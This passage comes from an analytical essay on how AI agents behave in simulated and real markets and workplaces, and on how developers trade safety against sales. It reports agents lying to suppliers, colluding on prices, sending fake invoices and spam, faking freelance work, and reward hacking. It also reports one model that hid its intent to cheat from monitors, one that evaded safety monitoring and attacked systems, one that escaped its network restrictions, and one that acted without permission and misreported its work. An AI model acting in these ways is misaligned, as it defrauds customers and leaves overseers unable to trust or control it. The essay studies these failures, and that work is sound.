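Payment worked less well because customers could recognise excellent work and obvious failures but judged anything in between poorly. For tasks that scored above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Customers also paid less than 95% of the agreed price for 14% of tasks that scored at least 0.5. Some of this underpayment may have been stinginess and some honest misjudgment, and a contractor would find it hard to tell which.

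Agents that paid fairly tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.438. A plausible reason is that contractors can raise their bids to make up for expected underpayment. If a customer usually pays only 75% of what it promised, a contractor that wants 100 for a job can bid 133, and underpaying saves the customer nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that the market eventually marginalises customers that judge work unfairly or erratically. That may be right, but the correlation accounts for only about 19% of the variation in wealth. They present the relationship by model family, and the families differ in other ways. For example, a model that judges work accurately may also be better at doing it.

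Liu and colleagues also tested disposition by telling agents to be honest, collaborative or adversarial. Instructions to be honest or collaborative didn't consistently reduce the payment problems, and markets with adversarial instructions had less trade between model families. The weak effect of honesty isn't surprising if many of the underpayments were mistakes, because an honest customer that can't tell good work from mediocre work will still underpay for some good work. The study compares whole markets under these instructions and doesn't report whether an honest agent earns more than an adversarial one, which we would need to know to predict which would spread.

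The market did worst when it replaced agents fastest. In one test, it removed three agents every three rounds, six times the usual rate. Over 24 rounds, that is about 24 replacements in a population of 25, compared with the usual four or so. Both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell severely. One possible explanation is that an agent that won't last long has little to gain from a good record. Another is that the richest agent after three rounds is more likely to be lucky than the richest after six, as Alchian's coin-tossing example suggests. The test doesn't separate these explanations.

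Another result complicates Hadfield and Koh's proposal to give agents traceable identities. When the agents learned which model family their trading partners belonged to, they mostly stopped trading outside their own, and neither quality nor wealth improved. A partner's family is much cruder information than its record, so this doesn't count against tracing individual agents, but it suggests that agents may use information about identity to favour others like themselves.

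### Price against reputation

Chiu and colleagues built a different market, AI-Work, which resembles a freelance platform. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or spends the round training. It can see the posted budgets, its rivals' reputations and who won earlier jobs, but not how skilled anyone really is. A formula stands in for the clients and gives each bid a score:

*U* = *q*^(1 − *w*) / *x*^*w*

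Here *q* is the agent's reputation for that kind of task, from 0 to 1, and *x* is its bid as a share of the client's budget. The weight on price, *w*, is normally 0.4. The final scores include a little randomness because real clients aren't perfectly consistent.

Suppose agent A has a reputation of 0.8 and bids 90% of the budget, while agent B has a reputation of 0.6 and bids 55%. A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.93, so B is more likely to get the job. If the weight on price were 0.2, A would lead by 0.85 to 0.75. With the usual weight, an agent with three-quarters of a rival's reputation has to bid about 35% less to get the same score.

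Reputation depends mostly on recent work:

*R* = (*r* + *Wa*) / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

After each job, the platform shrinks *r* and *s* by a fixed proportion, then adds the quality of the work, from 0 to 1, to *r* and the shortfall to *s*. Newcomers start at the market's average reputation, *a*, and *W* sets how much that average counts. In one experiment, *W* was 1 and old evidence shrank by 15% with each job. If *a* were 0.5, an agent with a long perfect record that scored 0 on one job would fall from 0.93 to 0.80, and ten perfect jobs would bring it back to 0.91. Reputation therefore drops quickly when quality declines, but past work, good or bad, soon counts for little.

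Eight language models competed for 100 rounds against two simple rule-based agents, one that specialised in certain tasks and one that pursued the biggest budgets.

| Agent | Market share | Average winning bid, as share of budget | Bids won | Rounds spent training | Reputation (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 0.55 | 92.6% | 2.9% | 3.34 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 0.74 | 58.9% | 1.9% | 2.80 |
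| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 0.78 | 55.8% | 5.6% | 3.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 0.73 | 52.6% | 13.0% | 3.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 0.86 | 18.6% | 0% | 2.68 |
| Specialist rule | 7.1% | 0.91 | 33.7% | 20.8% | 2.82 |

The winner, an open-weight model from OpenAI, underbid everyone and won nearly every job it bid on. Reputation predicted success poorly, since GPT-5 came second with one of the lowest reputations and Gemini came fifth with the highest.

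Clients don't seem to have received worse work for the low prices, since GPT-OSS-120B's reputation was almost as high as Gemini's. This may be because the agents didn't do the jobs in the main experiments. The simulation drew the quality of each job from the agent's skill level, which didn't depend on the price. A real contractor that wins a job at half the budget has a reason to do less work. Diagon's contractors could do so by choosing a cheaper model, but AI-Work's agents couldn't. They also couldn't lie about their skills or collude, so the experiments show that the market rewards shrewd pricing but don't test whether it rewards honesty.

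In a simulation by Chiu and colleagues, the market's rules affected how agents bid and trained. When each round's winning prices were published, agents undercut one another and trained less. Averaged over many versions of the simulation, winning bids late in the simulation were 61% of the budget under open bidding and 71% under sealed bidding. When clients paid according to quality instead of a flat fee, agents trained more, though how much more depended on the details of the reputation system. The clients' average benefit roughly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale. Agents given an extra prompt to think strategically cut their bids from 93% of the budget to 62% as the weight on price rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

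One prompt told agents to consider how good they were, what their rivals were doing and how to balance earning now against building skills for later. In markets where every agent ran on GPT-5, agents with this prompt took 14.3% of the work, compared with 9.7% for agents with a standard prompt to reason step by step. Because the model was the same, neither its general ability nor its values can explain the difference, which arose because the prompt made agents better at competing.

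When Chiu and colleagues let agents hold many jobs at once, work became concentrated even in a market of 100 agents that acted at random. On a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one agent has everything), inequality was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 kinds of job. Inequality was lower with more kinds of job because a reputation for one kind didn't carry over to another.

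### When sellers can lie

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) gave agents more room to misbehave. In one of their two markets, twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest operator runs some of the sellers and describes poor cars as good ones, writing each advertisement in a different style. Buyers see at most five listings at a time, with the price, the description and the seller's reputation, which is the share of the seller's last ten votes that were positive. When a dishonest seller's reputation falls below 0.3, the operator replaces that identity with a new one that has a reputation of 0.8.

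This is probably the best test of disposition among these markets, because the honest and dishonest sellers all ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The dishonest sellers took less than 5% of the revenue when the operator controlled three of the twelve sellers, and between 10% and 17% when it controlled nine, depending on which model the buyers used. Their reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, while honest sellers' stayed almost perfect. But the dishonest sellers had only poor cars, which could explain some of the gap. Karten and colleagues don't test whether the operator would have earned more by describing the same cars truthfully.

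Buyers could see the difference between the two groups' records but didn't systematically act on it. When there were six dishonest sellers, buyers prompted to compare the price, description and record gave those sellers about 30% less of the revenue than other buyers did, without buying noticeably fewer cars. A reputation system therefore needs buyers who pay attention to it, as well as a way to stop sellers from starting again under a new name.

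The other market tests restraint rather than honesty. Five firms sell the same product for a simulated year. Each firm sets a price every day, and customers buy from the cheapest firm they can see. A firm that runs out of cash goes bankrupt and can't return. When customers compared three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash in three trials went bankrupt, and the survivors raised their prices to more than three times cost. Ten of the 15 run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and they charged about twice cost.

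All three models faced the same rules, so this difference must come from the models. It isn't clear whether the difference is one of capability or disposition, since a firm that sells below cost until it goes bankrupt may be aggressive or just bad at business. Instructions also changed the result. Karten and colleagues told some firms never to sell below cost and to hold their price when rivals cut theirs. When customers could see only one firm, giving three of the five firms these instructions was enough to prevent most bankruptcies. When customers could compare all five, more than 65% of firms failed even if every firm had the instructions. Giving customers more information made the price war worse, much as open bidding did in AI-Work.

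They then trained a small model, with nine billion parameters, to keep such a market stable. Between 84% and 99% of the firms it ran survived, and the survival rate of ordinary rivals rose from zero to 68%. The restrained firms did better than the rivals they helped, which matters because selection would soon eliminate restraint that helped only rivals. However, the model had practised in this same kind of market against a fixed opponent, and it might do less well against rivals that learned to exploit it.

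Karten and colleagues also gave 20 models a combined score for stability, resistance to fraud, the market's survival and profit. Model size was a poor predictor of this score. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.57, while a Hermes model with 405 billion scored 0.18. Buyers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be steadier, although the score includes profit and so doesn't measure disposition alone.

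### Vending machines on the same street

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) mainly tested whether AI models could stay coherent over a very long task, running a simulated vending machine. Many couldn't, and even the best had runs in which they misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and never recovered. The test wasn't about values, but Andon Labs, which Petersson co-founded, has since found that models often lie when running the business. In the second version, each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

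In a July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the cut the next day. Sol then asked the management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

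Such price-fixing agreements don't last because a machine can earn more by undercutting its rivals. If three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. If customers always choose the cheapest machine, one that drops its price by a cent earns 64 cents a bottle on all the sales, almost three times as much, until its rivals respond. The managers in the simulation accepted complaints but never acted on them, so there was no penalty for price-fixing or for breaking a promise.

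Opus broke 11 agreements in that round, Sol broke two and Kimi one. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi, so Kimi finished far behind Opus despite breaking the fewest agreements. Vending Times reported that Opus won with $11,182, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists that figure as Opus's average when it ran a machine alone.

A September round had no price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, although its predecessor had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. But all three models lied to suppliers, in the Arena or on their own. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched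 the invented price without checking it, which saved Opus 5.5 35 cents a can.

| Model | Conduct that Andon Labs describes | Average balance when running a machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lied to suppliers, ignored valid refund requests | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments | $10,537 |
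| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds | $9,235 |

Astra, the most honest model in the table, made the most money, but this is weak evidence that honesty raises earnings. Astra may be a better negotiator and planner that can earn more without lying. Among one developer's models, better behavior went with lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 had largely given up the deception of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and earned less. Opus 5.5, which gave up cartels, also earned less than Opus 5. The solo test has no rivals to form a cartel with, though, so refusing cartels can't explain Opus 5.5's lower solo balance. Successive models also differ in many ways, so these comparisons don't show what any one model would have earned if it had behaved better or worse.

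Improvement from one model to the next also doesn't seem dependable. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes another Claude model that went back to lying to suppliers. It was the only model in its Arena round to start a price agreement, and it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. Andon Labs scores every model by its bank balance and tells the model this. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers admit that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the results are closer to a set of observations than a reliable ranking. Petersson thinks the results still have some value because, in his view, nobody has shown that current models can tell a game from real life, as people can.

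### Real money

Two experiments in late 2026 let AI agents deal with real customers, with poor results. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many unwanted emails that its email providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done, and the fake invoices in the experiment totaled $12,431. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that someone complained publicly. Most of the agents chose to sleep most of the time. The seven agents together earned nothing and cost nearly $3,200, most of it for computing.

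Spam and false invoices made no money in the experiment, but it doesn't show whether they could. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so recipients had little chance to pay one by mistake, as they might have if a fraudster had left the invoices open.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* set stricter rules. Three models each ran five businesses they had devised themselves, with $1,000 for each business. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 per business, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, but it sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on advertising. If a platform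 kept agents according to their profits after 77 hours, it would keep the least active one. A longer trial might reverse the order, since a new business usually spends money before it earns any.

Tests on freelance work show AI agents becoming more capable, but also sometimes dishonest. The Center for AI Safety has tested agents on the kinds of projects people post on sites such as Upwork. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably in 2025, and the leading models now manage about a fifth. Researchers noticed some agents faking the work, for instance by using an image generator to make what looked like a 3D rendering.

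The centre now measures cheating separately. It estimates the probability of cheating at 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the next lowest is 39%. Opus 5.5 also lied repeatedly to simulated vending suppliers, so a model that scores well on one test of honesty can do badly on another. A firm that hires an agent for accounting and later asks it to negotiate may get a less honest worker than it tested. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, says that instructions such as "do your own work" can sometimes control the cheating. That is somewhat more encouraging than Diagon's result, though copying an answer is a different failing from misjudging a contractor's work.

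None of these experiments observed paying clients choosing between AI freelancers over time. Chiu and colleagues cite several new marketplaces for AI agents, such as ClawGig and BountyBook. If the owners published their transaction records, these would be much better evidence than a simulation.

### What the rules decide

The markets differ in what their designers changed, so they support different conclusions.

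| Market | Differences in skill or model | Differences in disposition | Differences in rules | Could agents cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagon | Five models, five skills | Instructions to be honest, collaborative or adversarial | Visible identities, faster replacement | Yes, by underpaying or doing cheap work |
| AI-Work | Eight models, strategic prompts | None | Open or sealed bids, pay for quality, jobs per agent | No |
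| Agent Bazaar | Several models | Dishonest sellers, firms told or trained to show restraint | How many sellers a buyer sees | Yes |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Several models | Only what came with each model | None | Yes |

The evidence is strongest that market rules affect prices, training and the concentration of work, because Chiu and colleagues changed the rules while keeping the agents the same. The evidence on honesty is weaker. Dishonest car sellers earned little where buyers could review them, while a vending agent got cheaper soda by lying to a supplier that didn't check. This fits the idea that lying is profitable when nobody finds out, which El and Zou's results with a simulated audience also suggest. But the two markets differ in so many other ways that we can't attribute the difference in outcomes to reviews alone.

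Agents also respond differently to the same rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all its firms in business under the rules that bankrupted most of Gemini's, and Opus 5.5 refused to join cartels that its predecessor joined in a simulation where nobody punished either choice. Developers had presumably trained the models differently. As with Alchian's runners, a market can reward only the dispositions of the agents that developers sell, so a rule that makes honesty profitable does little good if every available agent is dishonest.

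Only Diagon copied successful agents and removed unsuccessful ones, and it copied a model and a skill. Nobody in these studies put honest and dishonest versions of the same model into one market and copied whichever earned more over many generations. Such an experiment would be fairly inexpensive and would test Ely and Szentes's claim that slight deviants spread when buyers' information is slightly imperfect. It would be worth repeating under different rules, since honest agents might die out under open bidding and flat fees but thrive when clients pay for quality.

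The platform's operator will choose those rules, and it usually wants its commission. If it takes a percentage of each sale, open bidding would cut its income per job by about a seventh on AI-Work's figures, so it has some reason to prefer sealed bids, which also leave agents more inclined to train. Its interest in catching dishonest sellers is less reliable. In the used-car market, purchases fell from about ten per round to six as the number of dishonest sellers rose from three to nine, which would worry any platform. With only three, fraud brought in less than 5% of revenue and buyers kept buying. A platform might reasonably decide that catching those three would cost more than it was worth, even though the buyers they cheated would want them caught.

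## Whether the job changes the worker

Buyers can choose only among dispositions that AI workers already have, but the work might create new ones. A firm could test a fresh copy of a model, like it, assign it to refund claims, and find a month later that it behaves differently than it did in the test. This problem is familiar to employers from people, who can start a job cheerful and end up resenting it.

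An AI model differs from an employee because its weights don't change while it works. The job can affect it only through the text in front of it, including any notes from earlier sessions, or through further training.

### The overwork experiment

Alex Imas, Andy Hall and Jeremy Nguyen looked for effects of the first kind in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, published by Free Systems in February 2026. Hall, a political economist at Stanford, set up Free Systems to run quick experiments on AI and politics. According to Infobae's *La sociedad necesita una reestructuración radical* (2026), the idea for the study came from MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents had brought up Marxism and others had approved. The usual explanation was that models absorb the politics of the academic texts they train on, but Nguyen suggested that the workload might matter too, since agents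 work a lot and get nothing for it.

The three researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four, asked it to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric, and varied four conditions.

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| The work | The manager accepted it quickly with specific feedback, or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds, saying only that it didn't fully meet the rubric |
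| Pay | Equal, unequal according to performance, unequal because of a coin toss, or skewed towards a system run by a human |
| The manager's manner | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| The stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

The researchers tested all 32 combinations, averaging 115 sessions each. Afterwards, the models rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI.

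Models that had gone through the repeated rejections expressed less faith in the system, by about 2% to 5% of the scale, or at most about 0.3 of a point. Free Systems also reports the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The effect was largest for Sonnet, at about −0.6. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average Sonnet session with repeated rejections would show less faith than about 73% of sessions without them.

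A small shift can produce a moderate *d* when a model's answers vary little. If Sonnet's shift was the full 0.3 of a point, its answers had a standard deviation of only half a point. The change was therefore fairly easy to detect, but it was small, and its size would matter more to a buyer.

Responses shifted most on the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and unions, and more inclined to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly, but the other two models didn't. Pay and the manager's manner made little difference, and the researchers gave no separate result for the threat of replacement. We can't learn much about incentives from the pay result, since the models learned how the credits were shared only after finishing the task and couldn't spend them.

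"Overwork" is also a slightly misleading name. The rejected models did more rounds of work, but their manager also wouldn't explain what was wrong, so the experiment can't separate the effects of tedium from those of arbitrary treatment. A worker in that position has some reason to call the system unfair, and on the narrower questions the models may have been describing what had happened to them, but that doesn't explain why they became more willing to restructure society.

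Imas, Hall and Nguyen's explanation is that the models were, in a sense, role-playing. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that models train on many online posts by people complaining about capitalism, and that a thankless task may lead a model to adopt the persona of someone who writes such posts. The three don't claim that the agents are conscious. They also found clear signs in some of the models' writing that the models knew they were in a study, which may limit how far the results apply to real work. They published on Substack without peer review. According to Infobae, Imas told Fortune that the models would be out of date by the time a journal published the work.

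### Notes to a future self

Starting a new session may not remove the effect, because many agents now write notes for later sessions so that they don't have to relearn things. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to leave a brief note for a future instance working in a different setting, then gave the notes to new agents doing the easy version of the work. Agents that inherited notes from the repeated-rejection condition expressed more radical views, on average, even though they had not been repeatedly rejected themselves.

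The notes rarely mentioned politics. One that Gemini wrote for its successor included the advice to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for a means of recourse in any new environment. Imas, Hall and Nguyen worry that firms won't read such files, because agents both write and use them.

The follow-up was small, and the researchers call it preliminary. Its instructions may also have exaggerated the effect. The researchers asked the agent for the most important things it had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites reflections on the manager. A firm would more likely ask for tips on the rubric, and an agent might then write nothing about how it felt to have its work rejected.

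### From stated views to conduct

An agent that says in a survey that society needs restructuring may still process invoices well. Imas, Hall and Nguyen suggested that agents might shirk or sabotage work if they thought the system was unfair, but they didn't test this. In June 2026, Hall told Gilson that the team still wanted to connect the attitudes to behaviour.

Anthropic (2026) describes a real case of an autonomous agent reacting badly to rejection. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, turned down its proposed code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The attack may have been a way to get the code accepted rather than a sign that rejection had changed the agent. From a single case, we also can't separate the effect of the rejection from the effect of any instructions the agent's owner had given it.

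In *Workerville*, a controlled experiment, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 210 office-style tasks, each with a chance to do harm, and varied the supervisor, the other agents on the team and the agent's memories. When they replaced a supportive supervisor with an adverse one, the share of runs with unauthorised disclosures rose by 46.8 percentage points, the share with destructive actions by 45.9 and the share with deficient work by 34.7.

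These effects are far larger than the shift in Sonnet's survey answers, but they come from a different treatment. The adverse supervisor spoke harshly and also pressed the agent to act before getting approval, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. The experiment therefore mostly shows that agents do harmful things when a supervisor asks them to, which is a problem of too much obedience rather than resentment.

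The results on memory bear more directly on the question about notes. Replacing memories that encouraged caution with hostile or reckless ones raised the share of runs with any harmful conduct by 33.5 points. Luo and colleagues then gave agents with hostile or reckless memories a supportive supervisor and protective colleagues, and harmful conduct rose by another 14.5 points. They say that human motives such as a sense of injustice can't explain this, and that current agents don't have such motives in the human sense. If the result holds up, a firm might do better to delete bad notes than to try to offset them with good management.

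### Learning what the group accepts

An agent can also learn from seeing what its colleagues get away with. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with a faulty automated test that correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat to pass the test, though the instructions forbade cheating. Exploiting flaws in the grading to earn a good score is called reward hacking.

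When agents worked alone with the basic instructions, 7% cheated. When Vaid added a sentence stating that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a colleague's cheating accepted then cheated too. Nobody had retrained the models, so the change in behavior came from the text they were given.

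Cheating carried over to new work in some conditions. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread without anyone labelling it accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

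Cheating passed through notes much less readily than political attitudes did in the overwork study. One possible reason is that there is little need to mention what the group tolerates in handover notes about a programming problem, while the notes in the overwork study were meant to give general lessons.

Models still differed under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But it had lied to suppliers in the vending simulation, so its reporting may reflect its training on coding tasks more than general honesty. Either way, a model's training limits how much the context affects it.

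### Training reward as a wage

The closest equivalent to a wage for an AI worker is the reward in reinforcement learning, because the developer gives it for results. A wage persuades someone to do a job, and they can stop when the pay stops, but a training reward changes the model's weights, whether or not the model wants anything, so the habit remains after the developer stops giving the reward. If the reward was badly designed, its effects can therefore last much longer than the training.

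In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learn to cheat on their training tasks. Vaid cites it among the evidence that this behavior, known as reward hacking, can spread to unrelated tasks. Similarly, in an experiment by Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code led a model to give alarming marital advice.

In a later and larger test, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), including MacDiarmid, took a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models and trained it on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew a model could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat. In simulations, it also attacked other organisations' computers without authorisation to find the answers to a test, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made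 such attacks.

The model appeared well behaved, though, in tests that had no clear grader or no way to score well by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task in hand. So it differs from Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which behave well while they wait for a chance to take control. Still, they say it would be very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong. A firm that tried the model on ungraded work could be pleased with it and see the cheating only after tying the work to a score.

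The researchers deliberately used faulty environments, and they describe the result as a plausible picture of what training might produce if Anthropic hadn't put significant effort into preventing cheating. Preventing it entirely is difficult, and penalties can backfire. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues in which developers used a monitor to penalise models whose written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to do so.

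### Paying by score

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran into the same difficulty in June when it tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is judged by how long a skilled person would take. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard setup, and Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

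| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other evidence that Sol wasn't significantly more capable than the best existing models, so a reader who believed the highest figure would have badly overrated Sol.

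A buyer who pays by score faces the same choice with less information. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 jobs. Agent A completes 60 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20, while agent B completes 70 honestly and fails 30. If the buyer catches none of the cheating, A passes 80 jobs to B's 70 and looks like the better worker. At £10 per pass, the buyer pays A £800 for 60 good jobs, or £13.33 each, but pays B only £10 for each good job.

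To correct this, the buyer has to count A's cheats as failures. If it only throws them out, A has 60 successes in 80 attempts, or 75%, and still beats B's 70%. Even when the buyer counts cheats as failures, B comes out ahead only if the buyer catches more than half of them. In the AI-Work market, paying for quality helped clients, but the simulation had access to the true quality of each job.

The buyer pays the developer, not the model, so the payment isn't a training reward. Paying by score can still affect how models behave. A firm may tell the agent how it will judge the work, and in Vaid's experiment one sentence of this kind was enough to produce a lot of cheating. The developer also has a reason to train its next model to pass the checks customers use, including the faulty ones.

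MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while referring to them in their reasoning. METR thinks that wording can affect how often a model cheats. In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest colleague that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheats in 84 cases from 54 to 18. The warning may have worked because it was specific about the fault.

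A drop in visible cheating isn't always good news. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### What outlasts the session

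A simple way to tell a lasting change from a passing response is to give new work to a fresh copy of the model that has no notes from the old job. The agents in the overwork experiment would go back to their usual answers, since their weights had not changed. Qi and colleagues' model would still cheat, because the habit is in its weights. But the new work has to include a score the model can raise by cheating, or the test will miss a disposition that shows only when there is something to gain.

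If an agent's behavior is a passing response to its situation, the firm can deal with it by clearing the agent's notes, explaining rejections or fixing a faulty test. Clear feedback takes little effort to give, so it makes sense whatever one thinks we owe AI workers. Removing a trained habit requires retraining the model, if the developer allows that, or buying another one. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal severe misconduct that came to light through security incidents. The company says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage such conduct.

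Temporary responses can also become lasting ones. In the feedback loop that Hadfield and Koh describe, a developer that trained on jobs that had passed a customer's checks would also train on the cheats that passed, so a reaction to one badly written test would become part of the next model. A firm that fine-tunes an agent on its own past work could do the same on a smaller scale. To prevent this, it would have to remove the cheats first, but those still in its records would mostly be ones it had failed to notice.

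## What sellers do when safety costs them sales

Removing a bad behavior from a model takes time and money, and the improved version may not sell better. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both faced public choices between caution and sales. Many other things changed at the same time, so these cases are weaker evidence than an experiment. But the companies had real money at stake, unlike the agents in simulated markets.

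### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave users inaccurate accounts of its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

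The model had also become better at finishing hard tasks. OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls "model laziness", where a model gives up before the job is done. Buyers want an agent that pushes through obstacles and stays within its permitted scope, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to combine the two, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

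OpenAI probably gave up less than the headlines suggested. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, so the company lost only the extra sales a better model would have brought. Andon Labs was testing a GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year, so the delay probably lasted only months.

In return, OpenAI protected its reputation at a bad moment. Its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes but that the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. If it had released a model that it knew tended to exceed its authority, it would have been much harder to defend itself after the next accident.

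An agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work is also a bad product, so profit and safety mostly favoured the same decision. We therefore can't infer from it what OpenAI would do about a fault that customers never noticed. GPT-6 Astra comes a little closer to that case. OpenAI released it despite rating its cybersecurity abilities "critical", and the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier models to attack unauthorised targets in simulations. But the institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for the test, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), so the result doesn't show how the product on sale behaves.

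### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, says that Anthropic replaced the pledge with regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a roadmap of goals that the company calls nonbinding.

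Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, because of competition, Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a rival. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to companies without them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

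If Anthropic stopped and its customers moved to a less careful developer, the public might be no safer, and Anthropic would have less money for safety research and less influence over the rest of the industry. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that the company has to stay competitive at building the technology it calls dangerous if it hopes to get its rivals to meet its standards.

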